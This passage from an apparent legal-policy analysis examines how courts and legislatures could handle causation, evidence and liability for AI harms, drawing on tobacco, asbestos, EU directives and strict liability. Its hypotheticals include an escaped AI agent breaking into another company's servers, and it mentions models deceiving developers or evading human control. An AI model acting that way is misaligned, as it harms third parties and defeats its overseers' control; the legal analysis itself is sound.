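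The presumption about exposure deals with tortious-aspect causation. Without it, the province would have to prove how many people would have smoked even if the companies had been honest about the risks. The presumption about disease covers only an unspecified part of the population, and the court still has to determine the cost.

The companies challenged the act as unconstitutional, arguing among other things that it interfered with the courts' role, applied retroactively and denied them a fair trial, according to the headnote to *B.C. v. Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd* (2005). The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected these arguments, reasoning that judges applying the act would still weigh the evidence and decide whether its conditions were met. CEI's *Tobacco Ruling Erodes Charter*, a commentary from an American free-market think tank, objected that the province could recover billions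 without ever proving that smoking had caused the illnesses. The province does not have to prove what caused any individual's illness, but it still has to prove that the product can cause disease.

Other provinces passed similar acts and brought their own suits. Quebec's act let smokers, as well as the province, rely on statistics alone to prove causation, and its courts applied that rule in a class action and awarded more than C$10 billion. After losing their appeal, the three main companies sought protection from their creditors in 2019. In 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, most of it for the provinces and territories. The provinces' own suits never reached a final judgment, so no court has tested how hard the presumptions are to rebut.

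A state could use the same method to recover the cost of treating people whom chatbots had harmed. It would need good evidence that a type of chatbot can cause the harm and some measure of how many cases it adds, and that research is at an early stage. It would also have to divide liability by something like hours of use instead of market share, which would penalise a developer with strong safeguards and many users. British Columbia introduced a broader cost-recovery bill in 2024 that could have applied to social media companies, but put it on hold after the companies agreed to talks.

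When individuals sue, section 7 of the tobacco act divides liability more finely. If a sick person cannot show whose product they used, the court may make each company pay in proportion to its contribution to the risk. The court may consider factors such as how toxic the product was, how much testing the company did and what it did to warn the public. Under an AI statute with a similar list, a court could make a developer that had tested its models well pay less than a rival of the same size that had not.

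### Full liability for every contributor

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after a person inhales the asbestos that causes it. Like the American asbestos workers, British victims who had worked for several careless employers could not show whose fibres had caused their disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed such victims to sue any employer who had materially increased the risk. In *Barker*, decided on 3 May 2006, it held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to that risk.

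Under that ruling, victims lost part of their compensation whenever an employer had gone out of business and no insurer could be found. There was a public outcry, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Compensation Act 2006*, and Parliament reversed the ruling within three months. Under section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Compensation Act 2006* (2006), any employer who is liable for exposing the victim must pay for all of the damage. That employer can then claim contributions from the others, normally based on how long each exposed the victim. Parliament made the rule retroactive and let people who had settled since the *Barker* ruling ask for more.

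The act determines how much a defendant pays. It applies only where the defendant is already liable in tort, for instance because judges accept an increase in risk as enough to establish causation. The act does not itself create a presumption of causation.

The result can be severe for defendants. In the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), asbestos from the defendant's factory had raised Enid Costello's exposure by only 18 per cent above what she breathed in from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that the factory caused her disease was about 15 per cent (18/118). The court still held the factory owner fully liable.

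Judges have kept the special rule narrow. In *Wilsher* (1988), a premature baby went blind after hospital staff carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions might also have caused the blindness. The House of Lords held that the hospital's failure to guard against one of five possible causes was no evidence that this one had caused the blindness. A user who confided in two careless chatbots resembles the asbestos worker, because the possible causes are of the same type. A user who was also depressed and had just lost a job is closer to the baby in *Wilsher*, and a statute copying section 3 would not help them.

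The statute is narrow too. Section 3 covers only mesothelioma, so in a 2016 case reported by the At Work Partnership, a victim of lung cancer from asbestos recovered only part of the damages. Full liability also could not help people who had nobody left to sue. The UK Parliament's *Mesothelioma Act 2014* (2014) set up a separate payment scheme for them.

### Liability in proportion to probability

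A strong economic argument supports the rule that Parliament rejected for asbestos. Suppose 100 attackers each try to break into a different hospital, and each successful break-in costs 100 million dollars. Without a certain AI model, 4 attackers would succeed. With it, the same 4 succeed and so do 2 others. The model has then caused two break-ins and 200 million dollars of harm, but none of the 6 hospitals can tell whether its break-in was one of those two.

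For each of the six hospitals, the chance that the model caused its loss is 2/6, or about 33 per cent. All six claims therefore fail under the more-likely-than-not rule, and the developer pays nothing. Under proportional liability, each hospital recovers a third of its loss, and the developer pays 200 million dollars in total.

If 10 attackers succeed with the model, it has caused six of the break-ins, so the chance that it caused any given hospital's break-in is 6/10. All ten hospitals win under the more-likely-than-not rule, and the developer pays $1 billion for $600 million of harm. Under proportional liability, it would again pay the right total, $600 million.

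| Successful attacks with the model (4 without it) | Harm the model caused | Chance that it caused a given success | Total award, more likely than not | Total award, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $200 million | 33% | $0 | $200 million |
| 8 | $400 million | 50% | $0 | $400 million |
| 9 | $500 million | 56% | $900 million | $500 million |
| 10 | $600 million | 60% | $1,000 million | $600 million |

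In general, if *b* attackers succeed without the model and *w* succeed with it, the chance that the model caused a given success is (*w* − *b*)/*w*. This is more than one half only when *w* is more than twice *b*, which is why English judges ask whether a defendant "doubles the risk". Proportional liability multiplies that chance by the number of successes, *w*, which gives *w* − *b*, the number of attacks that the model caused.

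The court already knows that the hospital's attacker succeeded, so the relevant group is the six attackers who succeeded, most of whom did not need the model. The fact that 96 of the 100 attackers would have failed without the model therefore does not show that the hospital's attacker would probably have failed too.

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985). He found that a fixed threshold can give firms too little or too much reason to reduce risk, while liability in proportion to the probability of causation gives them the right incentive, because their expected liability equals the harm they expect to cause. With six successful attacks, a safeguard costing 50 million dollars that stopped both extra attacks would be well worth buying, but under the threshold rule it would save the developer nothing.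 With ten, the same rule would let the developer gain by spending 800 million dollars to prevent 600 million dollars of harm. Near the threshold, preventing one attack out of nine would avoid 100 million dollars of harm but cut the developer's liability by 900 million.

In a negligence case, the share has to reflect the effect of the developer's carelessness, not of the model as a whole. If five attackers would have succeeded even with a properly safeguarded model, the carelessness caused one break-in out of six. Each hospital should then recover a sixth of its loss, and total damages fall to 100 million dollars.

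Proportional liability depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. Nobody observes the same attackers with and without the model, so experts would have to rely on trials that compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, and their estimates would vary widely. The more-likely-than-not rule also requires an estimate, however, and a small error near 50 per cent can decide the entire award under that rule but changes it only slightly under proportional liability.

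Proportional liability also compensates victims badly. Four of the six hospitals receive money for attacks that the model did not cause, while the other two recover only a third of their losses. English judges have generally refused to divide damages by probability. In *Hotson* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and there was a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded none. As Lord Phillips acknowledged in *Sienkiewicz*, the ordinary rule also makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for damage they did cause.

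A legislature that cares mainly about deterrence has good reason to choose proportional liability, at least where there are enough similar injuries to estimate the probability of causation acceptably well. It would probably want to set a minimum probability, so that people could not sue every developer with a 2 per cent chance of having caused their injury. But lawyers paid a share of the award would be less willing to take a case that could recover only a third of the loss.

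### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It kept full awards and instead used a presumption to relieve the claimant of part of the causal chain. Article 4 set three conditions:

1. The claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A court could also presume the breach if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence.
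2. It had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
3. The claimant had to prove that this output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

If all three conditions were met, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output. The defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. A failure to file paperwork would not trigger the presumption, because it could not reasonably have affected the output.

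The rule was stricter for claimants when the system was "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes systems used in hiring and credit scoring. Only breaches of certain requirements in that act, such as those on training data quality, human oversight or cybersecurity, counted against the provider of such a system. The presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link, so a provider that kept good records could find it easier to avoid the presumption. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

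Article 4 would have helped with tortious-aspect causation. If a user in Case C proved that the developer breached a relevant duty by leaving out a safeguard, it would have been enough that the omission was reasonably likely to have influenced the chatbot's replies. The user would still have had to prove that the replies led to the self-harm, which is the hardest part of that case. In the hospital attack, the patient would still have had to prove which model wrote the code and that the code made a difference.

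In July 2024, European Commission officials circulated an updated text of the *AI Liability Directive* (2024) to match the final AI Act. The Commission announced in its annual work programme in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so that October. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" on the text and said it would consider whether to propose something else. It was also trying to reduce the burden of EU regulation at the time. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. No court ever applied the presumption, so the withdrawal does not show that it was unworkable.

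### Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive

The EU has adopted presumptions for defective products, expressly including software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

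Article 10 first makes it easier to prove that a product was defective. A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". European Union lawmakers explained in the preamble that courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. This approach works better for exploding bottles than for chatbots, because there are few decided cases about what a defective chatbot typically does to its users.

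Article 10(4) adds a presumption for difficult cases, which will probably matter most for AI. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely but, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and states that the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes causation harder to prove. The defendant can contest the claimed difficulties and rebut any of the presumptions.

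The effect of Article 10(4) depends largely on the word "likely". The preamble contrasts it with national standards of proof that often require "a high degree of probability", so in those countries it makes causation easier to prove. American plaintiffs already have to show only that causation is more likely than not, so a state legislature that copied Article 10(4) without defining "likely" might change very little. To help plaintiffs, it would have to set a lower probability threshold or state that a substantial possibility is enough.

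For a European user in Case C, Article 10 covers more than Article 4 of the withdrawn proposal would have, because it extends to the link between the defect and the injury. The user could argue that nobody can easily prove what months of conversation did to a person's mind, and that the chatbot's defect is a likely cause of the self-harm. The developer would reply that this difficulty comes from human psychology, not the technology. The user has a reasonable answer, because the preamble refers to complex causal links such as the one between a drug and an illness, but the courts will have to decide.

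According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) that national courts may infer defect and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. It also barred rules under which certain facts would always prove causation.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions.

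The new rules also depend on national legislation. In June 2026 only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated on 17 August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws and eight other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

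Member states may not weaken or strengthen the presumptions, but they differ on related points. For example, most of the laws and drafts let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but Finland's draft does not.

### Constitutional limits on presumptions

The constitutional guarantee of due process limits the presumptions that an American legislature can create. The Supreme Court set out the main test in *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), which requires "some rational connection" between the fact the plaintiff proves and the fact the court presumes. The Court upheld a Mississippi statute that presumed a railway was negligent when its trains injured someone, partly because the railway had only to produce some evidence in reply.

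In *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929), the US Supreme Court struck down a similar presumption from Georgia. A train had hit a vehicle at a crossing, and the court held that the collision alone was no reason to infer that the railway had been careless, since the driver might equally have been at fault. The Georgia presumption also still counted as evidence after the railway had offered evidence against it.

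The court has since been more willing to uphold such presumptions. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), coal companies challenged a federal statute that presumed a miner's black lung disease came from mining if he had worked in the mines for at least ten years. The court upheld this presumption. It even upheld another that the companies could not rebut, treating it as a decision by Congress about who should receive benefits.

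A carefully drafted AI presumption should therefore survive. If a developer omits a legally required safeguard against self-harm, and a user self-harms after discussing suicide with the chatbot, it is rational to infer that the omission contributed. It is much less rational to infer that a company's model was used in a particular cyberattack merely because the model could have written the code, when several other models and many people could have too. The legislature could strengthen the connection by requiring more evidence, such as traces in the code typical of that model. Or it could avoid a presumption by making developers liable for carelessly increasing a risk. A court would then ask whether that policy was rational, which is an easier test to pass.

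### A model that left no trace

These statutes mostly help people who can already link a particular defendant to their injury. A neighbour knows where the factory is, a clinic records which vaccine it gave, and a former shipyard worker can usually name an employer. The patient in Case A often lacks the information needed to identify a defendant.

A legislature could presume that attackers used AI in attacks of a certain speed or sophistication. The rational connection between such attacks and AI use would become stronger as more attackers used AI. But the patient would still not know whose model the attackers used. Dividing the loss by market share would be unfair to careful developers, and it would miss many open-weight models, because sales and usage figures don't include private copies.

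The EU directive partly addresses the problem. Under its preamble, a product is presumed defective if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. To use that presumption, however, the patient must already know which product should have kept the log. A court can order a developer to disclose its evidence only after the patient has sued that developer and presented a plausible claim.

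## Records, disclosure duties and the incentive not to investigate

A presumption only helps a plaintiff who already has some evidence. In an AI case the developer holds most of the evidence, and some of it exists only if the developer chose to create it. A legislature can require developers to keep records and disclose them to injured people. But a disclosure duty only covers records that exist, and developers that expect lawsuits have a reason not to look for dangers.

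### What evidence a case needs

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Which model was involved and what it produced | The developer, a deployer or a hosting company |
| The exact model version, with its instructions and settings | Whether a missing safeguard would have changed the output | The developer |
| Test results | What the developer knew before release, and what more testing would have found | The developer and any outside testers |
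| Internal warnings and launch decisions | Lack of care and knowledge of the risk | The developer |
| Reports of similar incidents | That the harm was foreseeable | The developer, and sometimes a government agency |

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the account, time, request and reply for each use, including requests that other software sends through its application programming interface (API). The developer has no such record when an open-weight model runs elsewhere, although a company hosting it for customers may keep its own logs. Developers that could log everything don't always do so, and some offer business customers contracts under which they store no requests.

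Experts also need access to the model to test how it would have behaved with a safeguard. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert in *Raine* could repeat Adam's conversations only if OpenAI supplied the version he used.

### Discovery in American courts

Once a suit is under way in an American court, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, is already broad, so a new statutory right to see a developer's files would add little.

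However, discovery can't recover records that a company has already deleted. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a suit, but before then it may generally delete them on a routine schedule. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A minimum retention period would therefore help plaintiffs more than wider discovery would.

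Discovery also comes too late for someone who does not know whom to sue. The patient in Case A, the hospital attack, could sue the unknown attacker as "John Doe" and then subpoena AI companies for any record of the malicious code. The companies would probably object that the patient was only guessing. They might also rely on a federal privacy statute that stops many online services from giving private litigants the contents of messages, though it is unclear whether that statute covers requests to an AI model.

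### Disclosure orders in Europe

Courts in much of continental Europe give plaintiffs far less access to an opponent's files, so disclosure orders are a bigger change there. Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. According to the law firm CMS, the judge must limit the order to what is "necessary and proportionate", and a manufacturer can't refuse merely because the information is confidential. If the manufacturer disobeys, the court presumes that its product was defective.

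Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, points out that the manufacturer may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. This could matter a great deal in AI cases, because a patient's lawyer can do little with millions of raw log entries. The duty also applies to claimants, so a developer could ask for a user's conversations with other chatbots.

Article 3 of the European Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let people seek evidence before they sued. A potential claimant would first have had to ask the system's provider or user for the evidence. If that failed, a court could have ordered the company to disclose and preserve it, provided the claim was plausible. The rule covered only specific high-risk systems suspected of causing damage, so it would usually have excluded general-purpose models, including those in Cases A and C.

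Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, objected that victims must first have a way to learn that an AI system harmed them. For example, a rejected job applicant may never find out that software sorted the applications.

### Logging and incident reports

The EU's AI Act requires some records before anyone is hurt. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is much shorter than the three years an injured person has to sue under the Product Liability Directive. The logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027.

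American states have focused their reporting rules on the most dangerous incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

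These reports would probably not help in any of the three invented cases. SB 53 covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The hospital attack injured one patient, and a human attacker was in control. The escaped agent in Case B injured nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived it in that way. The chatbot user's self-harm is not covered.

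SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a plaintiff can't get a copy from the state either. The exemption does not cover the developer's own copy, which a plaintiff could still seek in discovery.

Two other duties in SB 53 may be more useful in court. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which lets a jury compare what a company promised with what it did. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Developers must generally pass those reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, which would make it hard for executives to claim that nobody had told them.

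To help people like the patient in Case A, a legislature would have to extend reporting to single injuries. It could also require a developer that discovers its model was used in an attack to notify the victims. State laws already require companies to notify people whose personal data a hacker has taken. The patient would learn from a similar notice that AI was involved and who developed it, at least when the attacker used a model the developer could monitor.

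### The conflict with privacy

If chatbot providers keep logs for future lawsuits, they will store the intimate conversations of millions of people who will never sue. A5607, a pending New Jersey bill on chatbots, would generally limit storage to two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It would also make providers liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill would therefore strengthen users' claims while limiting how long providers could keep the evidence for them.

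The deadline to sue for personal injury in New Jersey is also generally two years. In Case C, those two years would start no earlier than the injury. The conversations began months before that, so the provider could delete the first of them before the deadline. The gap is wider for children, whose two years generally start when they turn 18. Someone hurt at 14 could sue until age 20, about four years after the logs were due for deletion.

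A5607 follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model text from three advocacy groups. The January version limited storage to ten years, and the June version cut the limit to five. Both versions allow longer storage where another law requires it, so a statutory logging duty would override the limit. Both also let users download their own chat logs at any time, which would help the user in Case C but not the patient in Case A, where the relevant logs belong to the attacker.

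The model bill also bars any "government entity" from compelling a provider to produce chat logs without a wiretap warrant. This is presumably aimed at the police, but a provider could argue that a court ordering discovery is a government entity too. A legislature adopting the text should explicitly exempt civil suits.

In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September.

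A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring providers to keep conversations for a long time only if their safety systems had flagged them, as OpenAI's system allegedly flagged Adam's conversations. But providers would then have a reason to flag fewer conversations, since they would have to keep each flagged one for future plaintiffs.

### How liability can reward ignorance

Wagner (1997) described this kind of incentive in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs research showing that the chemical causes that cancer. The manufacturer is better able to do the research, but the law requires the plaintiff to produce it. A manufacturer can therefore generally avoid liability by doing no research, whereas studying its product may give plaintiffs the evidence they lack. Even exemplary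 testing does not reliably protect it from suits.

Wagner distinguished between what science cannot find out and what nobody has invested in finding out. Researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Basic toxicity tests are feasible, yet in 1997 no toxicity research was available for over 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce. Courts made plaintiffs bear both kinds of uncertainty. A similar distinction applies in Case C. Nobody can establish for certain whether the user would have come to harm without the chatbot, but the developer can test how often the chatbot encourages simulated users to hurt themselves.

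Wagner blamed the 80 per cent figure on failures in the market and in regulation as well as on liability, and knew of no study that had measured how liability rules affect safety testing for slow-acting harms. She also thought the incentive not to investigate might not apply where harm appears immediately, or where a rare disease points to one product. By that reasoning, a developer gains little from not studying whether its agent could break into another company's servers, because the victim may well trace the attack. It gains more from not studying whether months of conversation worsen users' depression.

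Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be especially serious for frontier AI. Agencies can require manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to run tests, disclose information or recall products, which partly offsets the incentive not to investigate. AI developers have no comparable regulator, and they hold most of the expertise needed to understand the risks. Some of the gravest risks, such as models evading human control or helping to make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan accepts that developers may not act only from self-interest, but considers it unwise to expect them to be much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

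Testing can also help a developer in court. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on its safety tests, including tests concerning users' mental health, which it says GPT-4o passed. The parents also rely on the testing, alleging that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google's Gemini by a day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

If a model passes a safety test, the result is evidence that the developer took care. If the model fails and the developer releases it anyway, the result is evidence that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. The developer's incentive to test is therefore weakest for the tests most likely to reveal a danger.

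Lawsuits can uncover dangers. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that plaintiffs' lawyers' own investigations helped start car recalls, often after the lawyers hired an engineer to examine the design. But these investigations usually begin only after someone has been hurt and has connected the injury to the product.

### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Strict liability would give a developer less reason to avoid creating records of its own carelessness, but Ramakrishnan points out that such records could still support punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for other losses alone may not deter carelessness enough.

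Under strict liability, the plaintiff would still have to prove causation but not breach. Evidence of causation would therefore be more damaging to a developer, which can strengthen the incentive to avoid creating it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would raise the risk of misuse but make attacks harder to trace.

Suppose that releasing the model through an API would lead to $100 million of harm, and that victims could trace 60 per cent of it to the developer. Publishing the weights would lead to $200 million of harm, but victims could trace only 10 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $60 million after the API release or $20 million after publishing the weights. Publishing would therefore save the developer $40 million, even though it would do twice as much harm.

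Negligence could reverse that result. If juries would consider the API release reasonable and publication careless, the developer would pay nothing for the first and $20 million for the second. But a jury might find publication reasonable too, given the benefits of open weights. Negligence also gives developers more reason to avoid records of their own carelessness. Ramakrishnan therefore finds the incentive problem worse under strict liability in one respect and under negligence in another.

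### Four ways to penalise ignorance

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider four changes, all of which would apply after a developer had tortiously injured someone:

1. The developer would pay extra damages, to the plaintiff or the government, if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident. In a milder version, it would pay them only if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
2. It would pay extra damages if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
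3. After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors would have to compensate the victims personally if the company had not employed such outsiders.
4. After certain catastrophes, the company would face penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors could be personally liable, if it had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used. The omission would have to be a plausible but-for cause of the harm.

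Personal liability could influence decision-makers. But companies commonly promise to cover their officers' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so the statute would have to restrict both. The fourth proposal relies less than the others on the developer's files, because a plaintiff could point to what a competitor did. It would also give a careful developer a reason to publicise its precautions, since rivals that ignored them would face greater liability.

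Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth studying but doubts they can adequately offset an incentive inherent in liability. One difficulty is that the plaintiff must win to receive the extra damages. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm. If the developer does not investigate, the victim has a 10 per cent chance of proving the claim, so the developer's expected payment is $1 million. If it investigates, its files raise the chance to 40 per cent and the expected payment to $4 million.

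Extra damages of $30 million for failing to investigate would make the two choices equally expensive, because 10 per cent of $40 million is also $4 million. If the victim's chance without an investigation were only 1 per cent, the extra damages would have to be $390 million. If the victim had no chance of identifying the developer, no amount would be enough. In practice, an investigation may also prevent future harm, which gives the developer some reason to investigate, especially if the problem is cheap to fix.

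Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt and empower independent parties to check the work. A regulator could then penalise a developer for not investigating even if no victim ever sued. The June version of the model chatbot bill by Winters and colleagues contains such a duty. It would require providers to assess the risks of suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and to publish information about the assessments at least quarterly. The state attorney general would choose the metrics, so providers could not pick tests they expected to pass.

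Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes using liability to make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. The proposal builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can make a company pay for the missing research. This could work well for claims about chatbots and self-harm, because many of them depend on the same unanswered scientific questions.

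### Keeping safety reports out of court

A legislature could instead make it less risky to investigate. American evidence law already does this in a small way. When a company makes a safety improvement after an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent. A developer can therefore add a safeguard after a death without the family being able to use it as evidence of negligence.

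Federal aviation law goes further. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes its conclusions, but nobody may use the Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the crash. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual findings, and they hire their own experts to prove the cause. Pilots and mechanics can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't use those reports to punish them.

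Congress applied the same idea to roads. To get federal safety money, states had to identify their most dangerous junctions, and they feared that injured drivers would use the information against them. Congress therefore barred plaintiffs from obtaining material that governments had compiled for this purpose and from using it in court. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld the protection but interpreted it narrowly, so records that an agency had collected for another purpose, such as a sheriff's ordinary accident reports, remained available from that agency.

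An AI statute could similarly protect a developer's report to a regulator but not the logs, test results and emails behind it. That might encourage frank reports, but it would do little to encourage testing, because the developer would still fear that a failed test could be used against it in court. If the statute protected test results as well, plaintiffs could lose evidence that they can't get elsewhere. Aviation has a public body that examines the wreckage after a crash. A legislature that copied the aviation rule for AI without creating an independent investigator could leave victims worse off, because the developer may hold almost all the evidence.

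A compromise would let plaintiffs use the results of a developer's voluntary tests to prove causation, but not to claim punitive damages if the developer had reported the results promptly and acted on them. The developer would still have some reason to avoid testing, but a bad result would cost it less.

### The shortage of independent experts

Two of Ramakrishnan's proposals require credibly independent investigators, and plaintiffs need independent experts to explain a developer's records to a jury. Few people have both the knowledge and the independence. Former employees of frontier labs founded and largely staff many of the leading organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of them still have friends at the labs and substantial financial interests in them. Their organisations also rely on the labs to grant access to models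 voluntarily, so they have a strong reason not to testify against a lab. Academics also have incentives to stay on good terms with the industry.

Under Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for plain malfunctions, some plaintiffs would not need an expert on breach, though they might still need one on causation. A legislature could give qualified testers a legal right of access to models, so that they need not fear losing access. It could also pay for court-appointed experts.

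Federal judges can already appoint experts, and one did so during mass litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1998 the panel of four scientists reported that the evidence did not establish a link between the implants and the diseases at issue. The report considerably weakened the plaintiffs' cases, so a legislature that funds neutral experts should not assume that their findings will favour injured people.

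## Strict liability in place of negligence

Strict liability removes the element of breach, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The plaintiff therefore needs fewer of the developer's records and may not need an expert on safety testing. Strict liability also removes tortious-aspect causation, so the plaintiff has to connect the injury only to the model, not to a careless part of the developer's conduct.

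Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove but-for causation, proximate cause and damage, which can be hard. The main difficulty in the hospital attack (Case A) and the chatbot case (Case C) would therefore remain. Strict liability would help most with the escaped agent in Case B, where causation is easier to prove and the developer's main argument is that nobody expected the behaviour. But the traditional doctrine covers only physical harm to people and property, so the company whose servers the agent broke into might recover nothing for its repair costs unless the legislature extended the rule to economic loss.

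### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability on a short list of activities. One of them is blasting with dynamite, which Weil uses as an example in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The usual statements of the rule come from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes and that many courts follow. The Second Restatement (1977) tells judges to weigh six factors:

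1. whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm
2. whether that harm is likely to be great
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how common the activity is
5. whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement (2010) reduces the test for an abnormally dangerous activity to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving does not qualify, although it kills many people, because it is in common use.

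Courts rarely add to the list of activities subject to strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic and flammable chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway argued that the company shipping it should be strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner disagreed, reasoning that careful handling can prevent such leaks and that negligence law already gives people a reason to be careful.

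Weil thinks training a frontier model easily meets the second condition, because almost no one has the computing power it requires. Weil expects the dispute to be about whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that strict liability fits AI because its creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do.

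One of the two obstacles Ramakrishnan sees is that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for instance, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to lie in the activity itself, which ruled out a claim against a gun maker over a criminal's shooting. That reasoning would defeat the patient's claim in Case A. It is less of a problem in Case B, where the developer was itself running the agent.

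The other obstacle is that building models with dangerous capabilities may stop being uncommon as more developers become able to do it. Whether the activity counts as uncommon will depend largely on how a judge describes it. Using a powerful model is already common, but training a frontier model from scratch could remain rare for years.

Neither obstacle binds a legislature, which can declare an activity abnormally dangerous by statute. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models. It would make developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill would leave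 existing claims for lesser harms unchanged.

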